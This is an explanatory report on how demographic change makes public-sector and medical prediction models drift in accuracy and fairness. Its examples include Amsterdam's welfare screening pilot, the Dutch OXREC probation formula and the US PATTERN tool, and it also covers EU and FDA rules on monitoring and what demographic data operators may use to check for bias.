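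The published figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in this dataset and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could therefore be wrongly flagged, which makes the gap between the groups look smaller than it was among applicants who did not need investigating. The gap was still large enough to worry the city. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers had the opposite biases, against women and Dutch nationals.

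The city responded by reweighting the training data. Reweighting to match a new mix of groups gives everyone in a group the same weight, but the city's weights also depended on whether the applicant was investigation-worthy. Suppose the data contain 1,000 Western applicants, 400 of them investigation-worthy, and 1,000 non-Western applicants, 600 of them investigation-worthy. Weighting the 400 by 1.25 and the 600 by 0.83 makes each set count as about 500. Applicants who needed no investigation get the reverse, 0.83 if they are Western and 1.25 if they are not. The weighted share of investigation-worthy applicants is then 50% in both groups, so characteristics that only stand in for nationality don't help the model's predictions. But the overall share is still 50%, so the weights don't make the data more like a population in which few applications need investigating.

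On test data, reweighting removed most of the gap by nationality, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also made the model worse for parents, whom it already flagged wrongly more often than other people. The city had not checked how the model treated parents. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live pilot.

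The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the City of Amsterdam's register entry, *Researchworthiness*. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, but was not noticeably better at finding applications that warranted investigation. In late November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000. Caseworkers took over the screening again, although the city's own analysis had found their process biased too.

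### What the threshold explains

The threshold can explain why Smart Check flagged too many people. Suppose its scores were calibrated on data in which half the cases needed investigating, but the true share among applicants is 7%. If nothing else differs, each applicant's odds of needing investigation must be multiplied by about 0.075, so a score of 0.56 means a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with a probability above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These figures are only a rough guide, because the 7% is the share caseworkers flagged, not the true share. But Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

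Neither a low threshold nor lower prevalence explains why the bias changed direction, and lower prevalence would have had the opposite effect. If the reweighted model had equal false positive shares in a test population like the one in the table, its false-positive rate must still have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. At those rates, in a population where few people in either group need investigating, non-Dutch applicants would be about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, so the old bias would have returned. Either the error rates within the groups changed, or the measurements were misleading.

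### Why the bias may have reversed

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The best-supported explanation is that the model was trained on people already under investigation but then had to screen all applicants. The bias could have reversed if honest Dutch applicants in the general pool resembled the suspicious cases in the training data more than honest non-Dutch applicants did, but the published figures do not show that they did.

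The reweighting may also have overcorrected when the city used the model on new applicants. This could explain the reversal by nationality, but it doesn't explain the reversal by sex well, because the city had not tried to correct the gap between men and women.

Another possible explanation is that the labels were biased. The city admitted that "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation, and a flag counts as wrong when staff decide the application didn't deserve it. If staff cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, any screener, human or machine, would appear biased against those groups. The pilot fits this explanation in that it showed the same pattern as the caseworkers' earlier decisions. But experts had also judged the first model's flags, and that test showed the opposite pattern, so the judgements would have to have changed between the two tests.

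Reviewers may have judged applications differently in the pilot than in the first test. In the test, experts re-examined old applications, and their verdicts had no consequences. In the pilot, a verdict could lead to a real investigation, and the staff who gave it knew what the model had advised. The city also wrote instructions to stop employees from trusting the model too much, which might have made some of them stricter about what they accepted. This is speculation, because neither the city nor the journalists measured how staff behaved.

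The small sample could account for part of the result. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be about 18%. That difference of 3.3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so chance alone could have produced it. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the reversal of two gaps. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which at the pilot's pace would have brought in about four times as many applications and halved the margin of error.

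### Pretrial scores after bail reform

Amsterdam tested its model on current applicants before relying on it. American courts, by contrast, have often kept using pretrial risk scores after bail reforms changed who was released and what help they received. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested if released before trial. Koepke and Robinson (2018) called the results "zombie predictions" because they reflect conditions that no longer exist.

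Kentucky's score treats people without a permanent address as high-risk. The Intercept (2020) reports that the Bail Project, a charity that pays bail for people who cannot afford it, helps its homeless clients get to court, and its local manager says they do return. This is one manager's account, with no count of missed hearings. Still, the score cannot reflect this help, because the form does not record it.

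After a reform, an old estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same risk score, and judges release only the 200 with the strongest family support. Of these, 20% miss court, so 20% becomes the estimate for everyone with that score. The other 800 would miss court 35% of the time if released without help. If a reform leads judges to release all 1,000, the true rate rises to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 35% = 32%, and the old estimate is too low. If the reform also pays for reminders and transport that halve the number of missed hearings, the true rate is 16%, and the old estimate is too high.

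Overstated risks are harder to correct because people detained for a high score never get the chance to return to court on their own, so the records contain nothing that contradicts the score. Better estimates may not be enough. The Intercept quotes the researcher Megan Stevenson as saying that judges took a "moderate risk" label to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

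### Swedish weights in Dutch probation

A case that came to light in 2026 shows what an agency can miss when it recalibrates a borrowed model once and then leaves it alone. Dutch probation services advise courts on suspects and convicted people, and use a formula called OXREC to estimate these people's risk of reoffending. They use it about 44,000 times a year, according to Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*.

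In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms", 2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security investigated OXREC, a formula that predicts reoffending. OXREC's weights come from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch services also apply them to suspects and to people convicted but not imprisoned. A 2018 validation on Dutch cases showed that the predictions were too high. The Dutch group used more drugs and had committed more violent offences than the Swedish group, yet reoffended less. The developers lowered everyone's predicted risk in the same way and left the weights unchanged. The formula's discrimination, meaning how well it separates people who reoffend from those who don't, was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The adjustment could not improve this because it left people ranked in the same order of risk.

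Seena Fazel, one of the researchers behind OXREC, told NL Times (2026) that it was incorrect to say the formula relied on old Swedish data, because his team had revised it for the Dutch population and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. Both sides were partly right, since the revised formula used the Dutch average risk but kept the Swedish weights of the characteristics relative to each other. Definitions also differed for 11 of the 13 variables. In Sweden, for example, a person counted as employed if they had paid work, whereas the Dutch services also counted volunteering and caring for children.

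The services had also decided not to use migration background. Instead of refitting the formula without it, the developers gave every person 30.75% of the weight for migrants, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had been migrants. Recalibration can correct for an amount added to everyone's score. The more serious problem is that the other weights were estimated alongside a variable that no longer distinguishes one person from another. The software also assumed that nobody had severe mental illness, so people who had it received scores that were too low.

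The largest errors came from faults in the software that were unrelated to the population. Since 2018 the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, and it used a wrong weight for drug problems. The Inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers through the formula and estimated that the faults together put about 21% of cases in the wrong category for general reoffending, two-thirds of them too low. The share among real clients could differ, and the Inspectorate did not examine how much the scores had influenced advice or sentences.

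The services could probably have caught these errors by comparing predictions with outcomes separately for prisoners and others. The errors averaged about 5 to 6 percentage points, which is easy to see in thousands of cases. An overall average might have hidden them, because the swap made one group's estimated risk too low and the other's too high. The services had been collecting data since 2018 that they could have used to refit the weights, but they had no clear policy for validating or maintaining the formula. The Inspectorate recommended regular validation and retraining.

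In a letter of 5 February 2026, the justice ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2026) announced a pause in the use of OXREC. It intended to bring the tool back after repairs because, it said, responsible use makes probation advice more efficient and consistent. It expected to report to parliament in the autumn.

### A yearly review in US federal prisons

Unlike the Dutch services, the US federal prison system has a schedule for reviewing its model. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Department of Justice to conduct an annual review of PATTERN, which estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. The first review, published in January 2021, found errors in how the department had scored and coded some items. The department rebuilt the model as version 1.3 and adopted it in April 2022. That same month, the attorney general changed the cutoff scores for the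 risk categories, which reduced racial differences in how prisoners were categorized.

In 2024 the National Institute of Justice published its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, which covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. The model ranked them by risk about as well as it had ranked people in earlier samples. Discrimination, which measures this ranking ability, was between 0.745 and 0.776, depending on the outcome and the follow-up period, compared with 0.75 to 0.79 in the samples that the National Institute of Corrections (2021) described in its *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*.

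The differences between groups were less stable. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and the review says that this overprediction "continued to worsen". It grew from 6.9 to 7.9 points in a year for Black women but shrank from about 6 points to just over 4 for Hispanic men. The model underestimated the risk for Native American men by 12.5 points. On the separate scale for violent offences, it underestimated the risk for Black men by 4.9 points, so no single adjustment by race would correct both scales. Rebuilding the model had neither solved nor worsened these problems.

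People's behaviour may not have changed. The model counts an arrest as reoffending, even without a conviction, so a change in whom the police arrest would also alter the gaps. The prison bureau is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on convictions. The reviewers say a trend in arrests cannot fully explain the result for Black women, because the model also overestimated their risk in its original development data.

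Even a yearly review can rely on data that is years old. The institute has to wait three years to see who reoffends, so its August 2024 report describes people who left prison about five years earlier. They left before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, so none of them had been scored with it in prison. The annual reviews did uncover coding errors and a worsening gap, but they could not yet show how the model performed in use, and the gap has not closed since it was found.

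### Consistency when people cannot leave

People can stop using a voice assistant they find useless, but someone who needs welfare will usually apply however badly the screening works, and a prisoner has no choice. A badly served group is therefore less likely to disappear from an agency's records than from a company's. But the agency also can't treat falling use as a sign that something is wrong.

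Agencies have to get that warning from complaints and consultation instead. Amsterdam's Participation Council, made up of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables from Smart Check. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued. Welfare records still omit people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. According to the Pulitzer Center, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find them.

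Public agencies are also expected to treat like cases alike, including cases that arise years apart. When a population changes, an agency may have to choose between treating people with the same score alike and treating people with the same risk alike. Suppose reoffending becomes rarer, so that a man with a PATTERN score of 40 now poses the same risk as a man with a score of 35 did five years ago. The low-risk category for men ends at 39. If the agency keeps that limit, the man who scores 40 today is not classed as low risk, although a man who posed the same risk five years ago was. If it raises the limit to include him, he is classed as low risk, although a man with the same score five years ago was not.

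The difference can amount to months in prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes, or 15 days if they remain in the two lower risk categories. Over 360 days of participation, the higher rate gives them 180 days of credit instead of 120. Prison staff can reassess people who are still in prison when the model changes. It is harder to correct a faulty OXREC score that a court read before passing sentence in 2019.

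Changing a score may also require legal authority that the agency's statisticians do not have. The First Step Act prescribes PATTERN's four risk categories, so retraining the model cannot add a fifth, and the department chose to submit its plan for new weights to the attorney general for approval. Amsterdam's elected council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, although the choice of threshold would help decide how many residents had to hand over bank records or let an investigator into their homes. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, objected that what counts as bias is a political question. The old score stays in use while political approval is pending. Federal prisons kept using PATTERN's original weights for 15 months after the first review reported errors in the data behind them.

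## What demographic data may operators use, and what do regulators ask of them?

EU law now allows operators to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The duty to monitor high-risk systems will take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can get advance approval for updates that address a changing population, but doesn't have to plan any. Operators without demographic records can estimate gaps between groups from names, addresses or public statistics. These estimates can be badly wrong, and a group's growth alone can make a measured gap appear to widen.

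### Why monitoring needs sensitive data

Amsterdam's Smart Check did not use applicants' nationalities, but the city needed nationality records to discover that the model was biased. An operator without such records can have a biased model and never detect the bias.

Organisations that hold demographic data can misuse it. The Dutch tax administration should have deleted its data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but in 2018 it still held this data for 1.4 million people. It had also used nationality to flag childcare benefit claims as risky. The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

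EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not among them, so a hospital can track the ageing of its patients under the ordinary rules. A record of which users stutter is health data, so the extra protection applies if a voice assistant's operator wants to collect it.

### What Article 4a permits

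*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act's new Article 4a lets providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them, process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The earlier rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, because bias in them can shut some groups out of public services.

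An operator who relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse, and the operator protects people's identities, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the operator documents that access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The operator deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
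6. The operator records why it needed the data and why nothing else would do.

The ban on sharing matters because the provider usually maintains the model while the deployer holds the records. A hospital could not use Article 4a to send its patients' ethnicities to a software company, but it could calculate error rates by ethnicity itself and send those.

The deletion rule suits a single investigation better than ten years of tracking. An operator monitoring fairness drift could keep the group-level results, delete the individual records and collect new ones for the next check. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that this kind of processing stay strictly necessary and narrowly defined, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict necessity test.

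Article 4a is only a permission for deployers and for providers of systems that are not high-risk. It does not require them to look for bias.

### What EU monitoring will require

The duties for high-risk systems arrive later than the permission.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Article 4a |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
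| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as welfare screening |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives operators a reason to leave an outdated model alone, because redesigning it for a new population could bring it under the full rules. The regulation does not specify whether a new intercept counts as a significant change, though complete retraining seems more likely to count.

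Article 72, as amended in the European Commission's online edition of the act, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still meets the act's requirements. The article does not mention demographic change, but one of those requirements, in Article 10, is that training and testing data be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. The data must also reflect the geographical setting.

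Read together, the two articles suggest that a provider should notice when a city's population no longer resembles the data behind its model. This is an inference, since Article 10 covers the data used in development and does not expressly require a provider to keep them up to date. The Commission's guidance could settle the point, although its template for monitoring plans will be voluntary. Because Article 10 refers to the intended population, a provider whose system has driven some people away could not comply just by matching the data to those who remain.

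*Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions, pass relevant information to the provider and, where they control the input data, keep it sufficiently representative. *Annex IV* requires documentation of the system's accuracy for specific groups, which later checks can use as a baseline.

Providers can also plan updates in advance. A "substantial modification" of a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment of whether it complies with the act. *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider specified the changes at the first assessment. *Recital 128* describes these systems as adapting automatically, but the act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes planned in the first assessment, so a provider should be able to plan a yearly manual recalibration in the same way.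 For most stand-alone systems, including welfare screening, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the plan.

### Planning for demographic change in US medical devices

In the United States, the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), describes how the maker of an AI-enabled device can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Adapting a model for adults to use in children would ordinarily require one, because it changes the device's intended use.

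A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The table uses invented figures to show what a plan might contain for a model that serves an aging patient population and warns hospital staff when a patient is deteriorating.

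| Part of the plan | What it could specify |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | A new intercept, or a new intercept and slope, fitted separately for patients under 80 and those aged 80 and over. The inputs and the alert threshold stay the same. |
| Data management | The latest 12 months of patients from every hospital that uses the model, with at least 100 cases of deterioration in each age group. The maker sets aside a third of the patients for testing. |
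| Retraining | The maker recalibrates if the average predicted risk in either age group is off by more than 3 percentage points, after checking that the data feed is working. |
| Performance evaluation | In both age groups, the new version must be better calibrated than the old one, and its sensitivity on the same patients must be no more than 5 points lower. |
| Update procedures | The new version runs for a month without showing staff its predictions. Hospitals receive notice of the change, and the maker can restore the old version. |
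| Assessment of benefits and risks | The expected number of extra or missed alerts in each age group, and the treatment effects that could distort the recorded outcomes. |

The plan has to include tests of sensitivity as well as calibration, because recalibrating a model while keeping its threshold fixed can lower sensitivity, as happened with the readmission model in the veterans' hospitals. It also needs a rule for groups with too few cases to test. The maker could leave the model unchanged for those groups or apply a larger group's correction, which may not fit them.

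Such a plan can only cover changes that somebody foresaw. A plan written for an ageing population would not authorise new inputs after a disease like COVID-19 arrived. The guidance is also not binding. A maker with an approved plan for ageing patients could still fail to notice that its patients had aged.

The FDA has said less about monitoring than about updating. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of a device, including performance monitoring. It recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits people similarly across groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put finalizing the draft on the "B-list", the second of its three lists, for the year to September 2026.

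The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists patient demographics among the changes that can cause drift, along with clinical practice, data inputs and health care infrastructure. The agency notes that makers mostly test devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked what should trigger a closer evaluation and how makers respond when performance falls. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request shows that the agency recognises the problem, but it proposed no policy and puts no obligation on anyone.

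### The US rule on discrimination by patient-care tools

A separate federal rule applies to the hospitals, clinics and insurers that use the tools. The Department of Health and Human Services issued it in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule forbids discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to machine learning models. Since May 2025 it has also required these organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

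This duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, but a tool's accuracy can diverge between racial groups even when race is not an input. The surgical models in the veterans' hospitals did not use race, yet the pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. The general ban would still apply to a hospital that used such a model, but the hospital would have no specific duty to examine it for racial bias, because the model does not use race. The rule also does not require regular measurement of errors by group.

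These duties were still in force at the end of 2025, but it had become unclear how much they would matter in practice. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules that treat a practice as discriminatory for its unequal effects, even without proof of intent. Fairness drift usually involves unequal effects without proof of intent. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension to gender identity, but not its duties concerning race, age or disability.

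### Monitoring with less data

Article 4a requires EU operators to consider other data before using sensitive records, and many operators elsewhere have no such records. Both groups have several alternatives.

| Method | What the operator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | Answers from a sample of people | Those who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Inference from names and addresses | Names, addresses and census tables | Wrong guesses distort the measured gap |
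| Public statistics | Each person's neighbourhood | It is hard to separate the effect of the group from that of the place |
| Totals computed on site | A hospital or agency that already holds the records | Totals for small groups can identify people |

Self-report is usually the best evidence of how people identify, but a change in who answers can look like a change in the population. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a clinic's patients. Half of its members state their ethnicity, compared with 80% of everyone else, so the group makes up only 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.64) = 13.5% of those who answer. If better explanations raise its response rate to 80%, its apparent share rises to 20%, although no new patients have arrived. An operator should publish response rates with the results. It should also monitor errors separately for people who did not answer, because dropping them could hide the worst-served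 patients.

Operators can use public statistics without collecting sensitive records about individuals. A clinic can compare its patients' ages with the census figures for its district to see which age groups are missing. It can also compare error rates between neighbourhoods. If the error rate is 12% in a neighbourhood where a group makes up 10% of residents, and 16% in one where it makes up 50%, the simplest explanation is that the rate is 21% for the group and 11% for everyone else. That assumes each group's rate is the same everywhere and that patients resemble their neighbours. If the second neighbourhood has an older scanner, the scanner could account for the higher rate, and there may be no gap between the groups.

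Whoever holds the records can compute the totals on site, as Amsterdam did when it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself. Hospitals that combine their totals can also hide their individual counts from the software maker. One hospital adds a secret random number to its count of missed cases and another subtracts the same number from its own, so the maker learns the correct sum but neither hospital's count. The maker still has to trust that the hospitals recorded and counted the cases in the same way.

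A published count can identify a person when the group is small. If a hospital reports that one patient from a small community had a missed diagnosis, neighbours may know who it was. Withholding small counts helps only if nobody can recover them by subtracting the other groups from the overall total. Another protection, differential privacy, adds random noise to each published count, typically about 1.4 cases at one common setting. That barely changes a sensitivity based on 100 events, but it typically moves a monthly figure based on five events by 28 percentage points. Publishing once a year reduces that to about 2 points, because the noise is added only once to a count based on 60 events, but it delays any warning.

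### How wrong guesses distort a gap

US health researchers developed a method for insurers that had no records of people's race or ethnicity to guess it from surnames and addresses. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to a group, so the odds are 60 / 40 = 1.5. If the group's members are six times as likely as other people to live in a certain area, the odds for a resident with that surname are 1.5 × 6 = 9, or a probability of 90%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. It also depends on census tables that become outdated as people move and marry.

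Now suppose a system makes errors for 20% of a newer group and 10% of everyone else, a gap of 10 points. The operator guesses who belongs to the newer group. It correctly labels 70% of the group's members, but also wrongly labels 5% of other people as members. If the wrong labels have nothing to do with the system's errors, then

measured gap = true gap × (share of true members among people labelled as members − share of true members among everyone else).

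When the newer group makes up 2,000 of 10,000 users, the operator labels 1,400 members and 400 other people as belonging to it. It counts the other 600 members among the remaining 8,200 users. The measured gap is 10 × (1,400 / 1,800 − 600 / 8,200) = 7.0 points.

| Situation | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| The group is 5% of users | 10 points | 4.1 points |
| The group is 20% of users | 10 points | 7.0 points |
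| The group is 20% of users, and the members it labels correctly have more errors (25%) than those it misses (8.3%) | 10 points | 11.8 points |

In the first two rows, the group grows from 5% to 20% of users and the measured gap widens by nearly three points, although the system treats everyone as before. The operator would see this as fairness drift. The measured gap widens because many people labeled as members of a small group don't belong to it, and the share of mislabeled people falls as the group grows.

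In the third row, the guesses are related to the errors. This could happen if members with the most distinctive surnames also have the strongest accents, and a speech system understands them least. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) took real mortgage applications with known race and guessed each applicant's race from location. Assigning applicants to their most likely group generally exaggerated the gap in approvals, by an amount that depended heavily on how sure the researchers had to be before assigning a label. Using the probabilities as weights instead tended to understate the gap.

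An operator can check its guesses about people's demographic groups against a sample of people who have stated their group, and should repeat the check as the population changes. The statistical methods for estimating group shares also need such a sample. The EU's restrictions on sensitive data apply to guesses too, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that they cover information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic.

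### When the categories change

A group can also appear to grow because officials have redefined it. The US census counted 9.0 million people of more than one race in 2010 and 33.8 million in 2020. The Census Bureau attributed the increase largely to changes in how it asked the question and coded the answers. In 2024 the federal government added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category for people it had previously counted as White. An operator that adopts the new category will see the White share of its users fall even if it serves the same people.

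An operator can ask a sample of people both the old question and the new one to see how many would move between categories. If 8% of those who chose "White" on the old form choose the new category on the new form, the operator can adjust its earlier figures. It should also recalculate past error rates under the new categories where it can, because moving people between groups can change the gap in error rates between groups as well as each group's share. Without individual answers from earlier years, it can only start a new series and mark where the categories changed.

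### Records turned against the people in them

Some people object to demographic monitoring because they don't trust whoever may hold the records later. Rules on access and deletion restrain an operator who obeys them, but a later government can change the rules. Reporting only totals does not fully answer the objection either. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by city block. The counts named nobody, but they showed where Japanese Americans lived, which helped the army plan their forced removal.

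This is a strong argument against a permanent register of every user's ethnicity, but a weaker one against a small survey whose answers the operator soon deletes. With 400 people from each group, an operator could measure the 10-point gap in the example to within about 5 points, and would hold sensitive data on 800 people instead of 10,000. It would have to repeat the survey to detect drift. If the newer group made up only 5% of users, the operator would have to approach about 8,000 randomly chosen users to find 400 members, even if everyone answered.

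Recruiting through community organisations would reduce that number, although their members may not be typical of the group. These organisations can also tell the operator whether people would mind being asked and what they fear would happen to their answers. If most would refuse, the operator can still test the system on paid volunteers who agree to the use of their data, as researchers do with speech recognisers. This would show whether the system works for people like the volunteers, but not how often it fails members of the group in everyday use.

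## Which settings should follow the population, and which should stay fixed?

Estimates of fact, such as a disease rate, should usually follow the population, and an operator can automate most of the updating. Standards, such as a healthy weight, and weightings, such as how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, should change only when someone with the authority to change them decides to. But keeping an old standard or weighting is also a choice that affects people. For example, fewer American children qualify for support as an intelligence test ages, and British opinions from the early 1990s were still affecting decisions about new medicines in 2026.

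### Three kinds of setting

Data about the people served can show that a factual estimate is wrong. If a model assumes that 10% of patients have a disease but 15% do, the model should change.

A standard sets the condition people should be in, or how badly off they must be to qualify for something. Data about the population cannot refute it in the same way. If food became scarce and every child in a city grew up shorter, the healthy height would stay the same even though the average height fell.

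A weighting is how much one interest counts against another, such as finding a cancer early against avoiding a needless biopsy. Researchers can use a survey to find out how people would weigh the two, but not to decide whose opinion should count.

One system can contain all three. Suppose a clinic uses a model to find children at risk of stunting. The share of stunted children is an estimate, the height below which a child counts as stunted is a standard, and the predicted risk at which the clinic sends a nurse reflects a weighting. If the clinic retrains the model on records that compare children with the local average, then chooses a risk threshold that fills its nurses' schedules, all three settings change together, and nobody may notice that the standard and the weighting were policy choices.

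A good starting point is the simplest rule, which is to update estimates automatically as the population changes and keep everything else fixed until someone decides to change it. But estimates involve more value judgments than this rule allows for, and a fixed standard can stop serving its purpose.

### Values inside estimates

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

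An operator must decide how much evidence of change to require before updating a model. Suppose a hospital's model predicts an average risk of 10%, and 24 of the last 200 patients (12%) have the disease. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a rate at least that high about one time in five. The hospital could wait for more cases or raise its predictions now, and raising them on weak evidence may be sensible if missed cases are much worse than needless tests. Setting an automatic trigger, such as recalibrating when the average error passes 3 percentage points, means making this decision in advance.

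The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. This is a good reason to keep predicted risks separate from the threshold for acting on them. But as Rudner had anticipated, scientists must still decide whether they have enough evidence to claim that a probability is 12%.

Heather Douglas wrote in 2000 that values enter at an earlier stage, when researchers turn observations into data. Pathologists examining the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin disagreed about which showed cancer. A pathologist who is most worried about missing a carcinogen has a reason to count borderline slides as cancerous. Amsterdam's staff had similar discretion over which welfare applications were "investigation worthy", and a model retrained on such labels learns the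 judgements behind them.

Douglas also proposed that values may affect how much evidence we demand but may not replace it, which seems right. An operator can require stronger evidence to lower a risk estimate than to raise it, but cannot enter a low disease rate because the clinic is full. Within that limit, estimates can follow the population automatically, as long as someone accountable has approved what counts as a case and what triggers an update.

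### Growth charts

Doctors use growth charts to compare a child with others of the same age and sex. The CDC, the US public health agency, built its 2000 charts from national surveys conducted from 1963 to 1994. It left out the weights of children aged 6 and over from the latest survey, which began in 1988, because obesity had become more common. Including them would have raised the 95th percentile, the cutoff for obesity, so fewer children would have been above it.

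A chart that followed the population automatically would have been useless for this purpose. By definition, 5% of the children whose measurements are used to make a chart are above its 95th percentile. If the agency had redrawn the line every year using that year's children, the obesity rate would have stayed at 5% however heavy children became, and a model trained on those labels would not have detected the change.

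The agency still used the newest survey for height at all ages, and for weight between the ages of 2 and 5. It had evidently judged one change in the population acceptable and another harmful. If the chart were meant only to describe how heavy American children are, leaving out data because of what they showed would break Douglas's rule. The chart is defensible as a standard, and the agency states its reason openly. But nobody chose the children of the 1960s and 1970s for their good health, so the line shows how heavy children were before obesity rose, which is not necessarily how heavy they should be.

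The World Health Organization tried to answer that second question for children under five. WHO's *Child growth standards* (2025) distinguishes a reference, which describes how children grew in one place and period, from a standard, which describes how they should grow and so permits value judgements. The researchers recruited 8,440 children in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. According to the CDC, they chose well-off communities, excluded mothers who smoked, and required that babies be fed mainly breast milk for at least the first four months. From birth to age two, average length was nearly identical at the six sites.

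If well-nourished children from six countries grow alike, a city that receives many migrants doesn't need a different growth chart for them. A chart that followed the group mix could do harm, because undernourished newcomers would lower the expected height and fewer of them would count as stunted. By contrast, WHO reports that its standards produced higher stunting rates throughout childhood than the older reference, which was based on artificially fed children in a single country.

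Even these standards reflect a weighing of risks. WHO calls a child under five obese only at three standard deviations above the norm. It chose this cautious limit because it lacked evidence about the effects of high weight at that age and did not want people to put young children on restrictive diets. For ages 5 to 19, WHO still uses a reference, a re-analysis of American data from 1977, so its better method covers only children under five.

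### Renormed intelligence tests

A fixed standard can also work against the people it should help. Publishers set the average score on an intelligence test to 100. For about a century, American scores rose around 3 points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect, so publishers periodically test a new sample and reset the average. A diagnosis of intellectual disability generally requires a score of about 70 or below, two standard deviations under the average, and difficulties in everyday life.

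As a test ages, fewer people score below the limit. If scores follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of people score below 70 when the norms are new. If the average then rises 3 points a decade, it reaches 106 after 20 years, and only 0.8% score below 70. Nearly two-thirds of the people who would have scored below 70 under new norms no longer do, although their rank among people their age hasn't changed. When the norms are updated, the share below 70 returns to 2.3% at once.

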